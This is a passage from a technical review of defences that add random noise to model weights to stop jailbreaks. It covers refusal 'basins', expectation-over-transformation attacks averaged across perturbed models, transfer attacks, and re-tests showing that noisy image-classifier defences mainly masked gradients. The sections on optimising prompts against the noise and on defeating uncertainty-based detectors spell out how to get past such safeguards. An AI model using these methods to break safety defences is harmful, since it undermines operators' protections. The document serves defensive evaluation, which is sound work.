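The noise level at which performance collapses is less certain than those figures suggest. The same paper reports a stable safety score at σ = 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with programming ability vanishing at 0.006. It also gives both 0.003 and 0.03 as the noise level at which the average safety score stays above 0.9. An operator can rely on the general shape of the curves but should remeasure the numbers.

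Chen and colleagues also suggest why they saw a basin while Peng and colleagues saw ability drift gradually. Peng and colleagues' benchmarks score the probability that the model gives to each answer, which changes smoothly. The score on a test of generated answers stays flat until the model writes a different answer. When Chen and colleagues switched to probability scoring, they got a smooth curve from Qwen2.5 7B. The difference matters for safety because a model inside its basin might still refuse every plain request while giving the refusal a lower probability. An adversarial prompt would then have less to overcome.

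Larger models tolerate more noise. The basin of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter model. But if successful attacks are also more stable in larger models, the defence would need more noise.

Easy benchmarks are likely to understate how much the noise degrades a model. Chen and colleagues report wider basins for simple tasks than for hard ones. In three models that also accept images, the ability to read text in a picture withstood more noise than the ability to do complex visual reasoning or to refuse harmful requests.

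### Why random noise does less damage than its size suggests

A weight change that is harmless in one direction can badly damage a model in another. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, keeping the change the same size as a typical random one. Along the worst direction they found, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, compared two specific directions. The alignment direction runs from a model without safety training to its aligned version. The harmful direction is the change produced by further training on harmful examples. They measured how far each model could move along each direction before it became unsafe:

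| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Both results are compatible with a wide safety basin because random noise spreads over very many directions. With d weights, a random draw moves the model a distance of about σ√d, but typically only about σ along any one direction fixed in advance. For 7 billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so noise with σ = 0.003 moves the model about 251 in total but typically only about 0.003 along a given harmful direction.

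Chen and colleagues measured a distance of only 26 between the weights of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B. The training that taught the model to hold a conversation and refuse requests therefore moved its weights about a tenth as far as this noise does. Even so, they found that the model kept most of its refusals at σ = 0.003. Large random noise eventually breaks refusals, presumably because many small disturbances add up.

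Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that changes orthogonal to the alignment direction rapidly destroy safety, but this can only be true of particular orthogonal directions, such as the one that harmful training follows. In their own measurements, a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.0085 with the alignment direction, so more than 99.99% of its squared length is orthogonal. Yet Peng and colleagues found the basin along random directions.

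Shaping the noise around these directions would gain little. A random draw has almost no component along any single harmful direction, so removing a few of them would hardly change it. Noise along the alignment direction alone could probably be much larger without harming refusals, but all the perturbed models would then lie on one line, and the attacker would face only one unknown number.

### The condition for a usable setting

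At each noise level, an evaluator needs to measure the share of plain harmful requests that the model answers, its scores on ordinary tasks (including hard ones) and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The last two measures are needed because a model that refuses everything, or produces only gibberish, has an attack success rate of zero under a competent judge. The test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The four benchmarks behind Chen and colleagues' main results cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and harmful requests, so they would not reveal whether the model wrongly refuses such requests.

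The judge should not rely on wording. For example, Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B and nine perturbed copies for a plan to hack a government database, with each model always outputting its most likely token. All the copies refused, but their wording varied.

Peng and colleagues used 80 requests at each step. If a model refuses all 80, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), so the test could easily miss a rise of one or two percentage points. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests, all refused. Those requests should also cover many draws of the noise, because results from one perturbed model are weak evidence about the next. The evaluator should report the worst draws along with the average, since some users may be served by a model with one of those draws.

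Call σ_attack the lowest noise level at which attacks fail often enough, and σ_cost the lowest level at which any of the three costs becomes unacceptable. The defence has a usable setting only if

σ_attack < σ_cost.

There may well be such a gap for existing prompts, judging by the few that Peng and colleagues tested. But an attacker who tunes a prompt to survive the noise raises σ_attack without changing σ_cost, so the evaluator has to measure σ_attack with prompts optimised against the noise.

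## Optimising one attack against many perturbed models

An attacker who has θ and the noise distribution can use the averaged-loss attack. In place of L(θ, x), the attacker minimises

J(x) = E[L(θ + δ, x)],

where E stands for the average over the noise, with each draw weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute J exactly for a large model, but a few draws give a usable estimate of its gradient.

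### The gradient of the average loss

Suppose there are only two perturbed models, equally likely, with losses L₁(x) and L₂(x). The average loss is ½L₁ + ½L₂. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of the average is ½∇L₁ + ½∇L₂. With Gaussian noise the sum becomes an integral over the noise density p(δ), and the same rule gives

∇ₓJ(x) = ∇ₓ ∫ p(δ) L(θ + δ, x) dδ = ∫ p(δ) ∇ₓL(θ + δ, x) dδ = E[∇ₓL(θ + δ, x)].

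The gradient can move inside the integral because p(δ) does not contain x. The attacker's choice of input has no influence on the noise. (The loss also has to be reasonably smooth in x. For a prompt, the gradient is taken at the embeddings, and the attacker still has to turn it into a choice of tokens.)

To estimate this gradient, the attacker takes K draws, computes the gradient on each perturbed model and averages them:

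ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓL(θ + δₖ, x).

The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error is proportional to 1/√K. If the gradient from one draw is typically off by 1 unit, an average over 4 draws is typically off by 0.5, and an average over 100 by 0.1. The attacker can reduce the error a little further by pairing each draw δ with −δ, which cancels the part of the error proportional to δ.

The attacker rarely needs high precision. Taking fresh draws at every step of the search also makes the errors of different steps partly cancel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that ten draws per step were enough against an image classifier that randomly switched off some of its neurons. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) used a different model at each of 50 steps, with only one model per step,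 so their attack took no more computation than an attack on one model.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and called it expectation over transformation (EOT). They wanted images that would fool a classifier from any angle and in any light, so they randomised a transformation t of the image, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise. They maximised the average of log P(target label | t(x)), minus a penalty for visible changes to the image, and sampled new transformations at each step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that the idea works for the average of any randomised function. To apply it to weight noise, the attacker only has to replace t with the noise δ.

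The method worked well on its original problem. Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, picked a random wrong label for each, altered each photograph to produce that label, and tested the result under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the altered images the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the unaltered photographs.

### From a low average loss to a high success rate

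The attacker wants a high s(x) but minimises an average loss. A bound connects the two for a language model that always outputs its most likely token. If the loss on a draw is below 0.69, the perturbed model gives the whole target opening a probability above 0.5. Every token in the opening then also has a probability above 0.5, so the model must produce the opening. The loss is never negative, so if it averages 0.069, at most a tenth of the draws can have a loss of 0.69 or more. The model therefore produces the opening on at least 90% of draws.

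The reverse does not hold, because a prompt can work on 90% of draws and still have a high average loss if its loss on the remaining 10% is very large. An evaluator should therefore count successes on the perturbed models rather than judge an attack by its average loss.

### Why the secret draw does not help much

J depends on the noise distribution but not on the particular δ that the operator is using. That δ is a sample from a distribution that the attacker can sample too, so a prompt that works on 95% of all draws has a 95% chance of working on the operator's. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the randomness as turning an attack with full knowledge partly into a black-box one, since the attacker can't see which random transformation the defence applies, but the 95% figure already accounts for the attacker not knowing the draw.

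The attacker can check this before sending anything by testing the prompt on draws not used in the search. If the prompt works on all of 100 such draws, s(x) is at least 97% with 95% confidence (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Athalye and colleagues chose their final settings for three-dimensional objects with a similar check, requiring about 90% success over 100 held-out transformations.

An attacker may only need to optimise over an approximate distribution. Athalye and colleagues could not model a real camera and 3D printer exactly, so they optimised over a rough simulation of both. They then printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. An attacker who has guessed σ slightly wrong is probably in a better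 position than Athalye and colleagues were, although nobody seems to have measured this for weight noise.

### A linear example

A model with a single score shows what averaging gives the attacker. Let the attack succeed when (w + δ)·x is positive, where w is a vector of weights, and let every entry of δ be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Without noise, the score is w·x. The noise adds δ·x, which has mean zero and standard deviation τ = σ‖x‖. The success rate is therefore

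s(x) = Φ(w·x / τ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z.

| Score without noise | Share of draws on which the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0.2τ | 58% |
| 0.5τ | 69% |
| 1τ | 84% |
| 2τ | 98% |
| 3τ | 99.9% |

All five attacks succeed every time on the unperturbed model. An attacker who stops at the first success may well stop at a margin near 0.2τ, and the attack will then fail on 42% of the noise draws. Noise has little effect on an attack with a large margin.

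A larger margin requires a larger change to the request. Suppose w has length 1, τ is 0.2, and a plain harmful request has a score of −1, so the model refuses it. The attacker changes the request by a vector of length ε. The best direction is along w, which raises the score by ε. (Assume the request is much longer than the change, so that τ stays about the same.) A change of length 1.04 brings the score to 0.04, or 0.2τ, and succeeds on 58% of draws. A change of length 1.4 brings it to 0.4, or 2τ, and succeeds on 98%. Raising the success rate from 58% to 98% therefore takes a change about a third larger.

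Athalye and colleagues also found that attacks on images needed larger changes to work across a wider range of transformations. This matters a lot for images because the attacker has to keep the change hard to see. Someone writing a jailbreak usually has no such limit and can add more tokens, unless the operator filters out strange-looking text.

The averaged loss keeps the search going after an attack on θ alone would have stopped. At a score of 0.2τ, the attack still fails on 42% of the draws, and their high losses push the score higher. Averaging has no other effect in this linear model. The average of w + δ is w, so the noise leaves the best direction unchanged, and an attacker who didn't know about the noise but continued to a score of 2τ would do equally well.

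That suggests a low-compute baseline for testing a noise defence, which is to attack θ alone and keep optimising well past the first success. If this attack also beats the defence, the defence was only stopping attacks that ended soon after they first succeeded on θ.

### How success can fall below half

In the linear model, an attack that succeeds without noise still succeeds on at least half of the noise draws. The noise term δ·x is as likely to be positive as negative, so if w·x is above zero, w·x + δ·x is also above zero in at least half of the draws. The linear model therefore can't explain a fall in success from 100% to 10%.

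Curvature is one. For a fixed prompt, write the score as a function F of the weights and expand it around θ:

F(θ + δ) ≈ F(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, and the matrix H describes how the score curves as the weights change. The middle term averages to zero, as before. The last term averages to ½σ² tr(H), where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures along each weight. If this sum is negative, noise lowers the score on average, and with billions of weights, many tiny curvatures can add up to a large drop. Suppose the prompt's score starts at 0.2τ and the average drop is 2τ. If the spread stays at τ, the success rate is Φ(−1.8), or about 4%.

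A search on θ alone can easily find a prompt whose score drops under weight noise, because it evaluates only F(θ). The averaged-loss attack evaluates the model at θ + δ, so the drop counts against the prompt during the search. Averaging can therefore lead the attacker to a different prompt whose score curves less around θ, as well as adding margin.

Success can also fall below half because the model has to produce several target tokens in a row. If the target opening has ten tokens and the model produces each one on 90% of noise draws, independently of the others, it produces all ten on only 35% of draws, even though the rate for each token is well above the 50% limit.

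The 50% limit also assumes that the noise is centred on the model the attacker used, so it doesn't apply to separately trained models. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, made 100,000 adversarial digits with an algorithm that moves along the boundary between two labels, which left the digits with almost no margin. They tested the digits on 100 networks with the same design and training data as the attacked one but different random starting weights. On average, a digit fooled 8% of these networks. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure was 36%.

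Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is too unpredictable for an attacker who must not fail, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport. That conclusion is hard to apply to weight noise, because their digits lacked margin by design and their attacker had no way to estimate the chance of success on one particular target. An attacker who knows the noise distribution can seek out margin and measure s(x) in advance.

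### Transfer to models the attacker has never seen

Peng and colleagues suggested optimising over perturbed models to make attacks stronger. As well as overcoming the noise, an input that works across many perturbed models tends to work on models outside the neighbourhood. The usual explanation is that averaging reduces overfitting and leaves mainly the weaknesses that many models share. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) formulate a family of transfer attacks as maximising an expected loss, though most of these attacks randomly change the image instead of the weights.

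The evidence comes from image classifiers. Gubri and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the target model's design and training data but not its weights. They treated the weights as a random draw from all those that training could plausibly have produced, and looked for images that would fool the average model in that distribution.

To sample from it, they trained a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) in cycles. Towards the end of each cycle, they added noise to the weights and saved copies. Five cycles gave 15 surrogate models. The attack then took 50 small steps, each using the gradient of one surrogate.

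The resulting images fooled a separately trained ResNet-50 94.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% for images made on a single network. The single network had less training (130 passes through the data, compared with 225), but the gap was about the same when both had 135 passes (84.9% compared with 57.0%).

Five independently trained networks also reached 94.5%, so the main advantage of sampling is that it takes less computation. The paper's abstract reports that sampling cuts training computation from 11.6 to 2.4 exaflops (an exaflop here is a billion billion arithmetic operations). The body gives 5.92 and 2.36 exaflops for equal success in one of the attacks, a 2.5-fold reduction. The smaller reduction is safer to quote because the paper shows how it arises.

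These surrogates vary more than perturbed copies of one model, since each cycle can settle on quite different weights. Gubri and colleagues also tried sampling from a Gaussian fitted around a single trained network. This worked well for how little computation it needed, but on ImageNet most of the improvement came from including several separate solutions.

A closer match to the averaged-loss attack on weight noise comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. In their simplest version, they took one trained classifier, added independent Gaussian noise to all its weights, and maximised the average loss over the noisy copies, with new copies at each step. They made the images on a ResNet-18 and tested them on six classifiers of other designs. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

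| Surrogate | Average success on six targets | Success on the hardest target |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 43.1% | 12.7% |
| The same model with Gaussian weight noise | 57.4% | 19.6% |
| Weight noise after further training | 79.0% | 41.5% |
| Further training, and noise partly shaped by the training data | 83.4% | 48.9% |

Weight noise alone added 14 percentage points. The further training, which lowers the surrogate's loss at the worst nearby weights and so keeps the noisy copies accurate, added more. Too much noise hurt the attack, and σ = 0.012 worked best without further training. On ImageNet, the full method fooled ten classifiers of other designs 91.3% of the time on average, against 27.7% for the fixed model and 72.3% for the best competing method. Success also rose with the number of surrogate models.

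In a follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues added noise to the image as well as the weights. They used a harder set of ten ImageNet targets, including vision transformers, whose design differs a lot from the surrogate's. The plain attack succeeded 20.5% of the time. Weight noise alone raised this to about 28%, and Gaussian noise on both weights and image raised it to 45.1% with no further training, so most of the gain from simple noise on these targets came from the image noise. The best version of the attack reached 75.2%.

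The best version fooled classifiers trained to resist adversarial images only 13.3% of the time. Transfer therefore depends on the surrogate and the target sharing weaknesses, and averaging over more copies of an ordinary model won't help if the target lacks that model's weaknesses.

In all these experiments, the attacker adds noise to a surrogate model and the target is fixed, whereas the proposed defence adds noise to the target. The defence should be easier to attack, because its perturbed models come from the same distribution the attacker optimised over. The transfer results matter more to an operator who keeps the weights secret, since an attacker could optimise a prompt on noisy copies of an open model and hope that it works on the operator's model.

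The image results may overstate how well these attacks would work as jailbreaks, because Gubri and Li counted any wrong label as a success in their transfer attacks. A jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer, which is closer to forcing one chosen label. Katzir and Elovici found that attacks forced the same wrong label on a new network less often than they caused any wrong label (2% against 8% for digits, and 23% against 36% for photographs).

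### When averaging should fail

The attack can't succeed if no single input works on most draws. For example, suppose there are two equally likely models and the input is a single number x. Model A gives the forbidden answer when x is within 0.5 of 1, and the attack's loss on it is (x − 1)². Model B gives the forbidden answer when x is within 0.5 of −1, and the loss is (x + 1)². The average loss is x² + 1, which is lowest at x = 0, where the attack fails on both models. The average loss is twice as high at x = 1 and x = −1, but each of those inputs works half the time.

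At x = 0 the two gradients are −2 and +2. They cancel, and more draws would not help because the true average gradient is zero. The attacker needs a different objective. If the loss is −log p, maximising the average of p leads to a point near 1 or −1 instead of 0. A prompt that works half the time is enough for an attacker who can retry, if the operator redraws the noise for every query. Li and colleagues treat the average probability and the average loss as interchangeable, which is harmless when the models largely agree but wrong here.

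Weight noise seems unlikely to split the neighbourhood this sharply. The operator needs every perturbed model to do ordinary tasks about as well as the original, which limits how different they can be. Still, the models could behave alike on ordinary tasks and differently on one strange prompt, so an evaluator has to check for a split.

Gradients from different draws can also partly cancel, leaving an average that is small compared with the random error in each draw. If the gradient from one draw typically differs from the average by ten times the average's length, it takes 100 draws to reduce the error to the average's length and 400 to reduce it to half that. A simple test is to compute ĝ twice from separate sets of draws. If the two estimates point in unrelated directions, either K is too small or there is little average gradient.

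Carbone and colleagues argued in 2020 that gradient-based attacks fail against Bayesian networks, which average over a distribution of weights, because the gradients cancel in expectation. Their proof assumes unlimited data and extremely large networks. Gubri and colleagues tested this by counting gradients that were practically zero before and after averaging over 15 models. On handwritten digits, most gradients from the Bayesian methods that Carbone and colleagues had used were already near zero in the individual models, so cancellation could not be the main cause. On ImageNet, where they could run only one of those methods, just 0.15% of gradients were near zero before averaging and 0.05% after.

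An attack that uses too few draws can overfit to them and fail even when a good input exists. In the linear model, suppose the length of w is still 1, the starting score −1, τ 0.2 and the attacker's change 1.4, but the noise vector is now as long as w. This much noise would ruin a language model, but it makes the effect easy to see. The attacker optimises against K fixed draws, so the change points along w plus the average of those draws instead of along w. It raises the score on a typical fresh draw by 1.4/√(1 + 1/K).

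| Fixed draws used in the search | Success on fresh draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 20 | 97% |
| No limit | 98% |

With a single noise draw, the attack gets a comfortable score of about 1 on the model used in the search but roughly 0 on the next model. Using fresh draws at each step avoids most of this drop without extra computation, since 50 steps with one new draw each use 50 different draws.

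Published evaluations have made this mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients* describes a defence that randomly resized and padded images. Its designers had optimised their attack against a small fixed set of random patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. An attack that sampled from the whole distribution reduced accuracy to zero. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) averaged over eight samples of image noise, held fixed for 20 steps, and found the attack much less effective when the noise was large. Large noise may protect the classifier, or eight samples may have been too few. To find out which, an evaluator has to increase the number of draws and steps until the attack's success rate on fresh draws stops rising.

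## Re-testing weight-noise defences on image classifiers

From 2018 on, several groups tried to defend image classifiers by adding random noise to the weights, and reported that attacks succeeded less often. When other researchers averaged the attack over many draws of the noise, most of the reported gains disappeared. All the evidence below comes from image classifiers, except for one simulated test on text.

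The two main defences considered here combine noise with adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to label the attacked images correctly. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss, then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 allows a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust even without noise, so a test of these defences has to separate the effect of the noise from that of the training.

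### Noise that training can adjust

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training set the amount of noise in each layer. The network uses noisy weights ṽᵢ in place of its ordinary weights vᵢ:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α·ηᵢ, where ηᵢ ~ N(0, σ²) and σ = √((1/N) Σ(vᵢ − μ)²).

Here N is the number of weights in the layer and μ is their mean, so σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. Each layer has a single multiplier α. If the weights average about zero, α means the same as it does in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

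Ordinary training drives α almost to zero, presumably because noise makes the training images harder to fit. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, α ended no higher than 0.009 in any layer. With adversarial training, it ended between 0.049 and 0.771 in the first five layers and below 0.01 in 12 of the 20. The defence therefore adds most of its noise near the input.

These are the results for that network, with attacks limited to ε = 8/255:

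| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Adversarial training and weight noise | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| The same noisy network with its noise switched off | 85.48% | 31.45% |

With its noise switched off, the network was less robust than one that had only had adversarial training. The gain of nearly seven points therefore came from noise present during the attack, which could either protect the network or merely mislead the attacker's search. (In a 56-layer network, switching the noise off left robust accuracy at 41.6%, slightly above the 40.1% for adversarial training alone.)

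Rakin and colleagues considered the possibility of gradient masking and rejected it, partly because their defence passed a checklist drawn from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The checklist has five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network beat attacks with full access.
- Attacks fail even when they may change the image without limit.
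- Random guessing finds adversarial images.
- A larger ε doesn't increase success.

Noise can hide part of the gradient without causing any of these. An attacker with a poor estimate of the gradient still does better with ten steps than with one, and succeeds once ε is large enough.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that this had happened. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked it with 10 steps of PGD and five random restarts. They repeated the attack with each gradient averaged over 25 draws of the noise. They also tested DeiT-S, an image classifier with a transformer design like that of language models, on all 1,000 classes, adding noise to only one layer of each block and averaging over five draws.

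| Network and ε | Robust accuracy, no noise | Weight noise, ordinary attack | Weight noise, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

At 4/255, the noise appeared to raise the ResNet's robust accuracy by almost 10 points, but under the averaged attack it lowered it by more than 6. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy versions in all, some with a separate α for each channel or weight and some with noise on the activations. Under averaged PGD, every one was less robust than the same design without noise. A one-step attack would not have revealed this on the transformer, where all six noisy versions were still more robust than the baseline even with averaged gradients.

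The noise may have made the networks less robust by weakening their adversarial training. The attack used in that training also relies on noisy gradients, so the network trains on less effective attacks. This would explain why the noisy ResNet was more accurate on unattacked images at 4/255 (82.02% against 78.12%) and less accurate on attacked ones. The network in the earlier table shows the same pattern with its noise switched off.

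The restarts may exaggerate the harm. If the evaluators counted an image as broken whenever any of the five attempts succeeded, each noisy network had five chances to make a random mistake, while the network without noise had none. The restarts can't explain the difference between the ordinary and averaged attacks, since both used five.

### Why more steps did not replace averaging

Rakin and colleagues gave a second argument that their defence did not rely on gradient masking. They raised the number of attack steps to 100 and found that robust accuracy levelled off after about 40. They reasoned that enough steps should eventually break the defence if the noise were only misleading the attack.

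That would be a good argument if the errors of different steps cancelled, but PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient and discards its size. A large correct gradient and a small wrong one therefore move the pixel equally far. For example, suppose a pixel's gradient averages 1 and has a random error with standard deviation 5 on each draw. The attack moves the pixel by a quarter of ε per step, and the average gradient stays the same throughout. After many steps, the pixel hovers around an average position that depends on the number of draws per step:

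| Draws averaged per step | Steps in the right direction | Average change in the right direction, as a share of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 47% |
| 5 | 67% | 77% |
| 25 | 84% | 94% |
| 100 | 98% | 99% |

These are long-run figures, so a thousand more steps with one draw each would still leave the average at 47%. The attack levelling off therefore doesn't rule out gradient masking. Smaller steps would help, as would summing the gradients of many steps before taking the sign. An attack that uses one fresh draw per step can work well with either change, but an evaluator can't assume that it will.

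### A distribution for every weight

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, gave every weight its own amount of noise. Their classifier is a Bayesian neural network in which each weight is

wᵢ = mᵢ + exp(sᵢ)·zᵢ,

where zᵢ is a fresh standard Gaussian number and training adjusts both the mean mᵢ and the spread exp(sᵢ). The training loss is the usual loss on attacked images plus a penalty for moving the distribution away from a fixed Gaussian. The penalty discourages the spreads from shrinking to zero. To label an image, the classifier averages its probabilities over several draws, and Liu and colleagues found 10 to 20 sufficient.

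On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.035 (about 9/255), they reported a robust accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 31.1% for adversarial training alone. Their attack partly accounted for the randomness by drawing new weights at every step. Even 1,000 steps made little difference to the result.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several draws at each step instead. He worked with STL-10, a set of photographs with only 5,000 training images, because problems in the published code kept him from testing the other datasets. He also tuned the settings of ordinary adversarial training to get a better baseline. His attacks ran for 150 steps, after which more steps no longer helped. In this table, "single" means one fresh draw per step:

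| Defence | No attack | ε = 0.035, single | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, single | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN as published | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained against averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

(The network without noise has no averaged figures because every draw would be the same.)

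Much of Adv-BNN's published advantage came from a weak attack, and some from a poorly tuned baseline. At 0.07, the original paper reported 21.1% for Adv-BNN and 7.0% without noise, a lead of 14.1 points. Tuning the baseline better removes 3.8 points of that lead, and averaging the gradient removes 12.5, which leaves Adv-BNN 2.2 points behind. At 0.035, its original lead of 10.2 points becomes a deficit of 0.3 points.

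Adv-BNN did better when training also used averaged attacks, beating the tuned baseline by 0.6 points at the smaller limit and 2.6 at the larger one. Zimmermann thought such a small advantage might come from the choice of settings. Training with averaged attacks also reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 59.9% to 53.2%, which supports the idea that noisy gradients had made the earlier training attacks too weak.

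Liu and colleagues state that the Bayesian network gives no defence without adversarial training. They also found that images made to fool an ordinary network did about 85% as much damage to a Bayesian network as images made on the Bayesian network itself. The language-model proposal is closer to the Bayesian network without adversarial training than to Adv-BNN, because it adds noise to a finished model without training it on attacks.

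### What the number of draws can change

In these defences, the attacker uses one set of draws to make the image and the classifier uses another to label it. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out what follows from this. Let m be the correct label's lead over another label, g the direction in which a change to the image shrinks that lead fastest (its length gives the rate), δ the attacker's change to the image, and φ the angle between δ and g. For a linear classifier, the attack overcomes the lead if

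‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ · cos φ > m.

Both m and g depend on the draws used for labelling. Averaging over more draws brings δ closer to the average direction, which raises cos φ and makes the attack stronger. But cos φ stays below 1 even if the attacker averages over unlimited draws, because g still varies from one labelling to the next. Däubener and Fischer conclude that averaging can't fully remove the advantage of randomness.

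The remaining advantage is smaller than it sounds. Suppose the average of g has length 1 and each draw adds a random part of length 3 at right angles to it. A typical g then has length √10 ≈ 3.16, and the cosine of its angle φ with the average direction is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316. The product ‖g‖ · cos φ is 1, the same as for a fixed network whose gradient is the average. An attack along the average direction is therefore as strong on average as it would be against that fixed network, despite the large angle. Noise can still make the outcome on a single draw less certain, but it weakens the attack on average only if it shortens the average gradient or increases the lead m.

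A similar cancellation explains why the number of draws used for labelling hardly matters. More draws bring g closer to its average direction, but they also shorten it. Däubener and Fischer raised this number from 1 to 100 in six noisy networks, two of which had noise on the image instead of inside the network. Under a one-step attack averaged over 100 draws, robust accuracy changed by less than one point in five networks and rose by about three points in the sixth. An operator who averages over more draws will get steadier answers, but probably not a more robust classifier.

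### When the average gradient is zero

In an ideal case, the average gradient could vanish altogether. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, state a theorem to this effect for Bayesian networks with enough weights to fit any smooth function, unlimited training data and a prior that favours no particular weights. It says that at almost every real image x,

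E[∇ₓL(x, w)] = 0,

where the average runs over the weights w that remain plausible after training. The argument has three steps:

1. Every fully trained network fits all real images perfectly, so its loss can't change along the surface on which the real images lie. Any gradient points directly away from that surface.
2. For each network with such a gradient, there is another that gives the same answers on all real images and has the opposite gradient.
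3. The training data can't distinguish the two networks, so they are equally probable and their gradients cancel.

A toy classifier with score x₁ + c·x₂ shows how this works. Every real image has x₂ = 0, so the data contain no information about c, and if the prior is symmetric, c = 5 is as probable as c = −5. Either network is easy to fool with a small change to x₂, but the average of their scores is x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂.

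In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove a version of it. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks with independent Gaussian priors and assumes the real images lie on a flat surface (a linear subspace). They also point out that the average gradient can be zero even when individual gradients are not.

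The theorem offers little support for adding noise to a trained model. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the cancellation occurs only if each network is as probable as its mirror image, and Gaussian noise centred on θ doesn't satisfy this. If training gave the toy classifier c = 5, its noisy copies would also average c = 5. The theorem also applies only to the averaged prediction. If an operator used a single draw for each answer, a positive change to x₂ would raise the score on half of the draws and lower it on the other half. Even if the gradient is zero at a real image, it may not be zero a short distance away, where an attack that begins with a random step would start.

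Carbone and colleagues supported the theorem with experiments on handwritten digits, in which Bayesian networks kept 97.0% or 93.8% accuracy under PGD, depending on the training method. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code, corrected the errors in the attack and repeated it, and accuracy fell to 2.19% and 0.07%. They dispute the experiments but not the mathematics of the infinite case.

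One error was that the attack code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities, and the networks already applied it themselves. With two labels, a second softmax turns probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, so the loss can only vary between 0.31 and 1.31, and its gradient is almost zero when the network is confident. The networks' scores were also large enough to cause numerical overflow, which made many gradients exactly zero. This fits Gubri and colleagues' finding that most of the gradients in such networks were already near zero before averaging.

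Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods on three image datasets. PGD with 40 steps and 10 draws per step cut robust accuracy below 10% in every case. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks scored between 4.23% and 5.25%, compared with 4.74% for an ordinary network of the same design.

They also tested detection, where the classifier rejects images on which its averaged prediction is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' detector is similarly based on disagreement among altered networks. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, a perfect detector would score 87.5% on their measure, random rejection would score about 50%, and a detector that always rejects clean images first would score 12.5%. The CIFAR-10 networks scored between 20% and 23% under PGD. Their predictions were more certain for many attacked images than for clean ones, although the attack hadn't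 targeted uncertainty. An attack optimised against the average prediction can therefore defeat this kind of detector as well.

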